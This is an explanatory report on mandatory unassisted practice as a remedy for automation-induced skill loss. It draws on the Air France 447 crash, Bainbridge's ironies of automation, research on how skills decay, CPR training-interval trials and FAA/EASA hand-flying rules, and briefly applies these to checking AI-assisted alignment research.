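# Required practice without automation as a remedy for skill loss, from cockpits to AI alignment research

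## What is unassisted practice, and why do professions ask for it?

Unassisted practice means doing a task, or its essential part, without the automation or AI that normally does it. Airline pilots switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Surgeons who usually work through small incisions take courses in open surgery, and schoolchildren take some math exams without a calculator. All of these practices stem from a worry that people who supervise machines will lose the ability to do the machine's job, or never gain it, and so be of little use when the machine stops or goes wrong.

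On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was on a rest break, and two copilots were in the cockpit. According to the 2012 *Final Report* by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer matched, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. One copilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed, and in less than a minute it had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles within which it can fly. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

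Left alone, the aircraft would have stayed roughly level, and it needed only small corrections to stop it rolling. The left seat's speed display was wrong for just 29 seconds. The copilot at the controls had flown 2,936 hours, 61 of them in the previous thirty days, but he had spent nearly all of his recent flying time watching an autopilot. Those 61 hours included one landing and two take-offs, and pilots of larger airliners fly by hand for only three to six minutes per flight, according to *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019).

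Lost skill does not fully explain the accident. Neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at cruising altitude, so they had never learned that particular skill. The BEA also faulted the cockpit displays, which did not show the crew that the speed readings disagreed, and the stall warning, which stopped when the measured speed dropped very low and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. One crash is not enough to establish that more hand-flying would have prevented it. But the case does show that a crew may have to take over without notice, with confusing information and only a few seconds to do something the machine normally does.

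### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described the general problem 26 years earlier, in five pages, and people who write about skill loss still start with it. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who mainly studied process industries, such as chemical works and power stations, where control-room operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows at the right levels.

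Her argument begins with the designer, who thinks of the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, which nobody selected to suit people's abilities. They amount to two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it fails.

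The second job is to take over from the automation. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. The difference lies in fine judgements of how much to adjust and when, which fade first when people stop using them. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore have become a novice again without noticing. Novices also cannot easily tell whether a swinging output means the plant is faulty or they misjudged the last adjustment. Since takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, the person taking over needs more skill than usual.

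Operators' knowledge decays along with their manual skills. People retrieve knowledge quickly if they use it often, and Bainbridge gives the contrasting example of a school subject untouched since the exam. She adds that operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is not enough without practical exercises. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

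Watching an automated system is hard too. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty, probably the most important part of the paper for AI, is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The person therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

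The argument also implies that the problem would worsen over time. Most of the operators who watched over automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand. The plants still depended on the skills those operators had gained from manual work, which their successors would not have.

Her remedy is unassisted practice. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short time on every shift. A company that finds this "laughable" must give them practice on a simulator instead. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that no one has thought of, so she wants training to build general strategies more than fixed responses. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

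Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own and gives no figures for how long a skill lasts, so she argues for practice without specifying how much. Practice is also only one of her remedies. Where stopping a process is simple and inexpensive, she would have it stop automatically. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot build one and a failure would be unacceptable, she would not build the plant. She recommends practice for the remaining cases, where someone has to keep the process running and has some time to act.

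### Deskilling and never-skilling

The copilots over the Atlantic and the control-room veterans had different problems, which writers on medical AI now name separately. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as the loss of skills a person previously had, and never-skilling as a failure to develop essential ones. Their third term, mis-skilling, means learning the wrong thing from a machine's errors. In this report, deskilling and never-skilling refer to cases where automation is the cause, either because it replaced the use of the skill or because it did the task while the person was supposed to be learning it. The vocabulary is not settled, and the review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for roughly what others call never-skilling.

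A doctor who has lost a skill can be compared with their own earlier performance, and in principle the cure is to bring back the practice that the machine displaced. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, suspect that never-skilling is harder to see. A trainee who never learned to read a scan shows no decline, and tests designed on the assumption that the skill is there will not detect its absence.

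There is more evidence for deskilling than for never-skilling. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes experienced endoscopists in Poland who found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after they had begun using it on other days. It also describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was no longer available, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Tsim and colleagues found no direct evidence of never-skilling among trainee doctors and treat it as a hypothesis.

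The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. With only one task and one quiz, the trial measured what engineers learned in the short term and didn't test whether they would lack the skill over a career.

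Not every missing skill is a loss, either. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from other researchers that surgeons who trained after laparoscopy (operating through small incisions, with a camera) became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. The example is imperfect because surgeons sometimes have to abandon the small incisions partway through and open the patient up. But the principle seems right, and hardly anyone regrets that people no longer learn to use a slide rule. Before asking people to practise a skill, a profession has to say what it still needs the skill for.

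### Three things practice can be for

One reason professions ask for unassisted practice is that a person must take over when the machine fails. That person has to work quickly and under stress, even after a long time away from the task. Bainbridge thought that responses drilled well past competence could "buy time" in an emergency, provided operators practised them often on a realistic simulator. Pilots practise hand-flying and surgeons take courses in open surgery for this reason.

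People also need skill to check whether a working machine's output is correct. This is verification in the strict sense only if it does not rely on the machine's own word, so asking an AI whether it is sure does not count. A checker can often take an hour and may not need to be fast or even fluent at the task, but does need to know what a right answer looks like and where errors tend to occur. This is difficult even for people well into their training. In one study that Abdulnour and colleagues cite, more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers that a language model gave to clinical scenarios. It is not obvious that doing a task by hand is the best way to become good at checking it, since a person can also practise checking directly.

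Unassisted practice is also meant to help beginners form a skill in the first place. Defenders of mathematics exams without calculators want pupils to understand numbers, and believe that doing sums by hand achieves this. That is a better reason for the exams than preparing pupils for calculators to fail. This kind of practice can stop or be reduced once the learner has the skill, but practice for taking over from automation has to continue for as long as the job does.

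People often confuse the three, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. For example, a study finding that pilots can still land by hand after months of automated flying is evidence about takeover, but it provides very little evidence about whether a programmer who has stopped writing code can still spot a bug in someone else's.

### Recommended, required, tested

Professions also differ in how firmly they ask for unassisted practice. Often a regulator, employer or teacher only recommends it. The AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, describes guidance that students should think for themselves first and check AI second. When practice is required, people must do the task themselves within some period or lose their standing. For example, when the Air France crew left Paris for Rio on 28 May, the second copilot had not landed an A330 since 9 March. He flew that leg himself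 because he needed recent experience to keep his qualification.

When a test is required, people must pass it, but they decide whether and how much to practise beforehand. Calculator-free exams and airline pilots' periodic checks are examples. A test measures the skill itself, whereas a practice requirement only counts practice sessions. However, a test measures the skill on just one day. The copilot who took the controls over the Atlantic had a simulator training session on 2 February 2009 and a check on 3 February. The check showed how the copilot performed with the training fresh in mind, but the emergency came four months later.

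Much of the unassisted practice that people call mandatory is only recommended. Pilots who commented in the survey behind Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* said that many airlines either do not encourage hand-flying on ordinary passenger flights or prohibit it, which suggests that it is not a legal duty. In medicine, the stricter ideas are mostly still proposals. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) discusses a framework by Ong and colleagues that would set a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians and deliberately interrupt their access to AI.

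Operators sometimes practice without being asked. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Researchers change how a model learns, build tests to catch it cheating or deceiving, and examine its internal workings for signs of what drives its answers. Almost all of this is software work. In a typical experiment, researchers write code that trains or questions a model, run it many times and analyse the results. AI agents can now write the code, launch the runs and summarise the results, usually much faster than a person could. Researchers who turn down this help complete fewer experiments, in a field that is trying to keep up with the systems it studies. As a result, many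 researchers now spend their time specifying and reviewing work they would once have done themselves.

The need to take over when automation fails is a weak reason for these researchers to practise unassisted. If the AI agent stops working, the experiment can wait and nobody is hurt, as with Bainbridge's plant that can simply shut down. The need to check the AI's work is a much stronger reason. A bug in an experiment can make a dangerous model look safe, and the AI that wrote the experiment may have the faults that the experiment is supposed to detect. A third reason is that newcomers may never have to learn to design and code experiments themselves. Today's senior researchers learned before agents could do it for them, much as the operators of 1983 had learned on manual plants.

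## How quickly do skills fade, and how often must they be practised?

Bainbridge gave no figures for how long a skill lasts without practice, but psychologists have been collecting them since the early 1900s. They train people on a task, test them, and test them again after a period without practice, called the retention interval. They usually report the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much trained people's scores differ. If everyone loses one standard deviation, a person who was average at the end of training now performs better than only 16% of the group did then.

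### The average rate of loss

For many years the best-known estimate of skill loss came from a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Arthur and colleagues, which used 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that people in those studies lost almost nothing when retested within a day, but roughly 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Longer gaps generally went with bigger losses, with a correlation of 0.51.

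The figures in between do not form a smooth curve, though. The average loss was about 1.0 after one to seven days and 1.5 in the second week, but only 0.65 after one to three months. Skills presumably don't recover without use, so the loss probably looks smaller because researchers tested different tasks at different intervals. Several of the studies asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, which probably fade much faster than any job skill. Half of the data points also came from intervals of a week or less, and only three came from intervals of more than a year.

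*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) pooled far more evidence, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It covered only skills that involve physical movement, such as performing CPR. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, while speed and scores combining speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined scores.

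These averages are a reasonable first guess at when someone needs a refresher, but they predict individual cases badly. In Tatel's dissertation, on which the 2025 paper builds, the length of the gap in practice explained about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% of the variation between speed results. Only 14 of the 493 retention intervals were longer than a year.

The averages may also be off, in either direction. In more than a quarter of the results, people did better after the gap than before it, usually because the gap was so short that the second test worked as extra practice. Even after long gaps, a test of ten golf putts lets people warm up as they go, and many researchers reported one score for all ten. Tatel therefore suspects that the true losses are larger. But the monthly loss in accuracy was 0.11 standard deviations smaller on real-world tasks than on artificial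 laboratory ones. That difference is bigger than the average loss of 0.08 a month, so the average may well be too pessimistic for skills people use at work.

Because Tatel and Ackerman left out tasks with no physical component, their rates of skill loss do not apply directly to reading a scan or finding a bug.

### Thinking skills fade faster than manual ones

In the study that most clearly separates manual from mental skills, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying (flying by the cockpit gauges) and then kept them from flying for four months. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well. But they had become significantly worse at the mental part of the job, which includes recalling the steps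 of a procedure, keeping track of which ones are done, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal.

Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that pilots should learn hand-eye skills thoroughly and then practise them occasionally, but that cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well they were learned. Casner and colleagues see the same idea in the licensing rules. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by looking out of the window, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity. The airline pilots they studied had never stopped flying but usually left the work to automation, and their hand-eye skills had likewise held up better than their cognitive skills.

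The meta-analyses mostly agree that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also linked greater cognitive demands to greater decay.

Both Wang and Tatel found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones. A complex task here is one that has many distinct steps, needs close coordination or takes place in changing conditions. One possible reason is that complex tasks take more effort to learn. Tatel could not rule out that the difference arose because the complex tasks were mostly real ones and the simple tasks mostly came from laboratories.

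Skills that follow a fixed sequence may fade especially quickly. Taking a rifle apart is one such skill, with a set order and a definite end, whereas keeping a sight on a moving target is a continuous task that needs constant small corrections. Early reviewers thought people remembered continuous tasks better. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, but they thought this was because most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive. Wang's results supported the early reviewers' view, while Tatel's did so only for scores that combined speed and accuracy. I would not build a training schedule on this distinction alone.

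### Learning a skill well, and learning it again

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. It may not improve performance much on the day, but it is meant to make the skill last longer. In a 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel cites, Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit (effect size 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but this is weak evidence against overlearning because 87% of their studies did not record enough to show how much had taken place. Tatel suspects that skills are protected when they become automatic. Few trainees get that far, apart from groups such as soldiers who drill repeatedly with their weapons.

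The timing of practice matters as well as the amount. Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, pooled 63 studies and found that practice spread over several sessions with gaps between them had an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations over practice done all at once. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks*, a review of 317 experiments on remembering words, found that the best gap between sessions was longer when the final test was further away. Spacing helps with practical work too. Hagman's US Army study, *Effects of Training Schedule and Equipment Variety on Retention and Transfer*, found that spacing out repetitions improved both how well people retained maintenance skills and how well those skills carried over to other settings.

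Spaced practice can look less effective than daily practice while training is still under way. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, gave nursing students four CPR sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. All the students already held a life-support certificate, yet the groups' average scores for chest compressions at the start were between 55 and 62 out of 100, below the pass mark of 75. By the start of the fourth session, the daily group averaged 90 and the quarterly group 81.

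In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) retested the students three or six months later and found that the groups no longer differed significantly. Students whose sessions had been one or seven days apart had got worse, while those with gaps of 30 or 90 days had not. The researchers suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and then lengthening the gaps.

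People also relearn a lost skill much faster than they first learned it. In 1906 a psychologist named Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. These experimenters usually could not match their old performance at the first attempt, but they regained it in less time than they had first needed to reach it. Quick relearning helps someone who can spend a morning warming up much more than it helps someone giving CPR, whose patient may depend on the first few compressions.

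### Trials that varied how often people practised

Some of the best evidence on how often to practise comes from CPR, because a manikin can measure every compression. Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned nurses to train every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session the nurses made up to three two-minute attempts, with coaching and a display of their performance, and stopped once they gave "Excellent CPR". This required at least 90% of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully released.

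After a year the researchers tested all 167 participants:

| Training interval | Gave excellent CPR at one year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly training was clearly better than any of the other schedules, although about two in five nurses in that group still fell short. The monthly group also had many more sessions in total, so the trial does not show whether the benefit came from shorter gaps or simply from more practice. This may not matter to a hospital choosing a schedule, since monthly training provides both.

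Other CPR researchers have suggested much longer intervals. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between training every three months and every six, with average overall scores of about 96% and 95%. They concluded that six months may be enough. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method*, a study of nursing interns, cites a survey of 205 medical students that led to a recommended interval of 18 to 24 months, the time it took for the students' retention to fall to around 70%.

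Much of the disagreement probably comes from the groups using different standards for adequate skill. Anderson and colleagues measured how many people met a demanding standard, which many individuals can miss even when the average score stays high. A profession therefore has to decide what level of skill it needs before it can say how often people should practise.

Practice between formal sessions helps too. Tatel found that accuracy fell more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, in studies where people had occasional chances to perform the task. Sometimes that chance was just an earlier test, so regular testing may help preserve a skill as well as measure it.

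### Working out an interval

A simple formula shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that a skill shrinks by the same proportion every month:

R(t) = R0 × exp(−t/τ)

Here R0 is the level of skill straight after practice, R(t) is the level after t months without any, and τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how slowly the skill fades. After τ months, about 37% of the starting level is left. If R* is the lowest acceptable level, practice is due when R(t) has fallen to R*, and solving for t gives:

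t = τ × ln(R0/R*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone scores 0.95 after practice, must not drop below 0.80, and has a τ of 12 months. The interval between practice sessions is then 12 × ln(0.95/0.80), or about two months. Raising the floor to 0.90 shortens it to just under three weeks. If the floor stays at 0.80 but the person only reached 0.85 in training, the interval is about three weeks, which is one reason good initial training reduces the practice needed later. Doubling τ doubles the interval.

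Real skills do not follow this curve exactly. The medical students' average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. If they started at 100%, the drop in the first month implies a τ of about nine and a half months. Keeping them above 70% would then require a refresher after three or four months, yet they were still at 74% after 18. The survey compared different students at each point, which may explain some of this pattern, but a single τ does not fit a steep early drop followed by a long flat stretch. Tatel used a straight line instead, after finding that curves either fitted no better or implied that skills improve with disuse.

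The best interval also differs from person to person. In their 2022 study, Oermann and colleagues gave some students personal schedules, using a computer model that estimated how fast each student learned and forgot. The model set each session for the day it predicted the student's compression score would fall to the pass mark of 75, within limits of seven days and six months, and updated its estimate after every session. Most intervals ended up near one limit or the other, so a single interval would have suited few students. After a year, the students with personal schedules scored better than those who trained every six months and about the same as those who trained every three months. However, only 225 of the original 475 students finished the study, and the company that makes the manikins funded it.

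Performance can differ between parts of the same skill. The nursing students in the 2020 trial placed their hands correctly about 96% of the time at the first test, but fewer than half of their compressions were at the right speed. A single τ for "CPR" would hide this, just as a single τ for "flying" would hide the difference that Mengelkoch and colleagues found.

So τ has to be measured for each skill, preferably for the part whose failure would do the most harm. The cleanest method is to score only first attempts and to test separate groups after different gaps, because anyone tested twice has had extra practice. Asking people how much they remember is easier but less reliable. Schendel and Hagman, in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, tried using soldiers' own estimates to schedule refresher training and found the results "suggestive but not definitive".

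## What do aviation rules say about flying by hand, and do airlines follow them?

Neither the US nor the European aviation regulator has set an interval of this kind for hand-flying on ordinary passenger or cargo flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline pilots to practise a short list of hand-flown manoeuvres in a simulator every two or three years, but it only advises airlines to let pilots practise on ordinary flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives similar advice with more reservations. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for compulsory practice on the job than it might seem.

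### What US airline pilots must do

The binding rule that deals most directly with hand-flying is section 121.423 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA published in the Federal Register (2013). Airlines did not have to comply until 2019, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General of how the FAA oversees cockpit automation.

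The rule covers "extended envelope training", which is mostly practice at the edges of normal flight. The text in force in July 2026, in the eCFR's *Pilots* (the eCFR is the online edition of the regulations), lists these exercises:

- slow flight under manual control
- loss of reliable airspeed readings, under manual control
- an instrument departure and arrival under manual control
- recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft has reached a dangerous angle or speed
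- recovery from a bounced landing
- recovery from a full stall and, on aircraft that have one, from the stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down to prevent a stall

Pilots must have practiced recovering from a bounced landing within the past 36 months and the other required maneuvers within the past 24. They must use a high-grade full flight simulator, but an airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask the FAA to approve another method for up to a year.

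The second exercise recreates the situation the Air France crew faced over the Atlantic. Pilots learn to ignore the false readings and fly by the aircraft's pitch and engine power alone. Other parts of the regulations add hand-flown exercises, including a take-off and an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure.

Two years is a long gap, since the mental side of the skill got significantly worse within four months in Mengelkoch's study. Most of the list is rare emergencies, and only the departure and arrival item resembles a normal flight. How well simulator drills prepare pilots for a real surprise is a separate question.

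The law requires very little hand-flying in the air. Pilots may not use the autopilot for take-off or below 500 feet in the initial climb, unless the FAA has approved a lower height for that aircraft. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may fly 1,000 feet above or below one another, pilots have to use the autopilot because it holds altitude more precisely. Airline pilots therefore cannot legally use normal flights to practise the high-altitude hand-flying that the Air France copilots had never learned.

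### What the FAA recommends on ordinary flights

The FAA began encouraging pilots to fly by hand on regular airline flights with a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). An analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and asked airlines to find suitable times for pilots to practice, such as periods of low workload.

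A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), added details about what to practise and when. It recommended hand-flying "when conditions permit", and for a whole flight only where "practicable and permissible". The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) expanded the advice and made it a little firmer, dropping both phrases. The agency now wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly the entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight, although pilots of jets that cruise above 29,000 feet cannot follow the last part literally.

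None of this is compulsory. The circular opens with a notice that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law", and the two alerts only recommend action.

Flying by hand is also not a single thing, because a pilot can switch off three systems separately. The autopilot steers the aircraft. The autothrottle, or autothrust, sets engine power. The flight director steers nothing, but calculates where the nose should point and shows the answer as a cue on the pilot's display. The FAA suggests practising with five combinations:

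| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On | Steers by following the cue |
| On | Off | Off | Steers by following the cue, and sets power |
| Off | Off | Off | Works out where to point the aircraft, steers and sets power |
| On | On | Off | Sets power only |
| Off | Off | On | Works out where to point the aircraft, and steers |

The flight director probably matters most. A pilot who follows its cues practices moving the controls, but the computer works out much of what the aircraft should do. With the flight director off, pilots have to work that out themselves from the basic instruments, which they call flying on raw data. An airline could therefore report plenty of hand-flying while its pilots got little practice at flying on raw data, the skill they are most likely to lose.

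The captain decides when to practise. The FAA lists what to consider: weather and terrain, time of day, fatigue and other physical or psychological factors, the crew's experience, how busy the airspace is, the condition of the aircraft, and how demanding the air traffic control instructions or instrument procedures are. It advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daylight.

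This is sensible for any single flight. Over a career, though, the pilots who most need practice may get the least, because inexperience counts as a reason to leave the autopilot on. A respondent to the airline survey that Halldale reported complained that less experienced pilots practise less and so have no way to become experienced.

Long-haul flights carry extra crew to let pilots rest, so each pilot gets fewer take-offs and landings. The FAA asks airlines to have specific policies that give these pilots regular time at the controls, and to plan how pilots will regain their skills after a short or long absence.

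### Why there is no quota

The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas for hand-flying unless they have "validated scientific evidence" for the number. It gives ten hours a month as an example of a quota to avoid.

The advice originated in *Recommendation 16-9* from ACT ARC, a committee through which the aviation industry advises the FAA on airline training. In 2016 the committee's working group wrote that it was "not aware of any current evidence to support a specific target", and that the question should be reopened if such evidence appeared. The FAA kept the condition in 2017 and added the word "validated" in 2022. In the terms of the previous section, nobody had a τ for hand-flying that they trusted enough to base a rule on.

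A ten-hour quota could also be far from current practice. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes per flight would need 120 flights to reach ten hours. In *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association, nearly half of the pilots reported making fewer than five flights in a typical working week.

A quota might also lead a captain who is short of hand-flying hours at the end of the month to switch off the autopilot in bad weather, or to fill the time with easy straight-and-level flying that teaches very little. But without a quota, an airline can have a policy that encourages hand-flying while its pilots do almost none, and inspectors have no standard to enforce.

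Counting particular exercises might work better than counting hours. When IATA asked pilots about their airline's limits, some replied that they fly raw-data approaches at least once a month. These approaches are easy to count and exercise the mental side of the skill. But there is no better evidence for a monthly quota than for a ten-hour one.

### Europe's more cautious advice

In June 2025, EASA revised its bulletin on flying by hand, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). Every page carries a notice that the recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA judged that the problem the bulletin addresses did not justify a binding safety directive.

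EASA agrees with the FAA that constant use of automation does nothing to maintain hand-flying skill. It encourages airlines to include more hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", in line operations. But it deliberately distances itself from the FAA's circular, which raises the possibility of extensive hand-flying during normal operations. EASA says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise on commercial flights. It also wants airlines to write those conditions into their operating manuals and use flight data to check whether hand-flying makes flights less precise.

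The disagreement is about who should bear the risk of practice. Pilots practising on a commercial flight might make a mistake that hurts someone, which can't happen in a simulator. But a pilot who has practised only in a simulator may make a worse mistake when the automation fails in flight. EASA gives no figures for either risk, so its caution is based on judgement, as is much of the FAA's enthusiasm.

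The United States has tried to get other countries to take up the issue. In 2019, it joined with Canada, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago to present *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards. The four countries asked for a worldwide study and pointed out that ICAO's training standards left out many of the hand-flown manoeuvres that US pilots have to practise.

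Their most striking figure was that manual flying errors caused or contributed to 92% of accidents related to flight path management worldwide between 2009 and 2016. This is weaker evidence that pilots need more practice than it looks, because in these accidents the crew did not keep the aircraft on a safe path, so handling errors will be common among them. The figure also doesn't measure how many of those pilots were short of practice, and a cautious regulator could cite it as a reason to keep the autopilot on.

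Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO-sponsored working group found that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. The group also found that training and guidance have not kept up with cockpit technology.

### How much hand-flying airlines allow

The inspector general's audit was an early test of whether airlines had acted on the FAA's advice. Between March 2014 and November 2015, auditors visited nine airlines picked at random from 81. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This written policy was much like the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

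The auditors also found that only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how often their pilots used the autopilot. None of the nine specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand in the initial simulator programs that the auditors reviewed. The FAA had not checked whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand-flying, and had given its inspectors no guidance on how to judge whether pilots had enough opportunity to fly by hand.

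The inspector general recommended that the FAA develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed, but said the new simulator rule already covered this. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, later surveyed airlines for the FAA about how they had responded to the 2017 alert.

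Nine airlines is a small sample, and the visits took place before the 2017 alert and the 2022 circular. IATA surveyed 5,650 pilots across most of the world, and only 36% said that their airline allows and supports hand-flying without limitations. The share was 57% among pilots based in Europe and 13% among those based in the Middle East and North Africa.

IATA asked pilots which policies applied at their airline and let them choose more than one answer. Of 4,044 pilots, 2,358 said that their airline encourages hand-flying when weather, traffic and workload make it safe. However, 1,238 said that their airline's policy is to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and disengage it as late as possible before landing.

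The survey cannot show how many pilots face an outright ban. IATA also asked whether airlines allow hand-flying "within specific limitations", and 31% of pilots said no, but some probably meant that their airline has no limitations. The results count pilots rather than airlines, so one big airline can affect them more than several small ones. Only 224 respondents were based in North America, so the survey provides very little evidence about whether US airlines follow the FAA's advice.

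Flight recordings are better evidence of what pilots do. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, ICAO's regional safety group for the Americas, includes data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. This fits Rice and Winter's estimate. FAA officials had told the inspector general's auditors that pilots use automation about 90% of the time, but admitted that no industry-wide analysis supported this. On a two-hour flight, 90% would leave 12 minutes of hand-flying, so the officials may have overestimated how much pilots fly by hand.

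The most recent survey is by International Development of Technology, a consultancy. Its president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results at a training conference in late 2025, in a talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale gives the number of airlines in the survey as 22 in one place and 23 in another, and the main percentages fit 23 slightly better.

The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. About 17% of the airlines teach manual flying only in simulators. All the European airlines said they use both simulators and line operations, which is surprising given EASA's caution. Yet 30% of all respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. The Europeans all claimed to know, but Advani was sceptical of some of their answers.

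Training managers have an obvious reason to describe their own programs favourably, and two dozen airlines are too few to represent the whole industry. Respondents disagreed about whether some hand-flying during line operations should be mandatory. Advani leaned towards keeping some of it voluntary, and planned a further, anonymous survey for 2026.

In October 2026 Mohan Ranganathan, a safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, was still making this complaint in The New Indian Express' *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026). But none of these surveys tracked the same airlines over time, so they show what airlines allow but not whether a decade of official encouragement has changed how pilots fly.

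### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

Many pilots have little choice about when they fly by hand. In IATA's survey, some described airlines that forbid hand-flying above 10,000 feet, require autothrust at all times, or prohibit raw-data approaches. One pilot's airline also bans visual approaches unless there is no other option. Rules like these can limit hand-flying to the first and last few minutes of a flight, while the computer still supplies the guidance cues and controls the speed.

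Air traffic procedures further limit pilots' opportunities to fly by hand. Many busy airports now use precise satellite-based routes that are better suited to autopilot. Seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their number of such arrival routes between 2010 and 2013, and the inspector general expected opportunities for hand-flying to keep declining.

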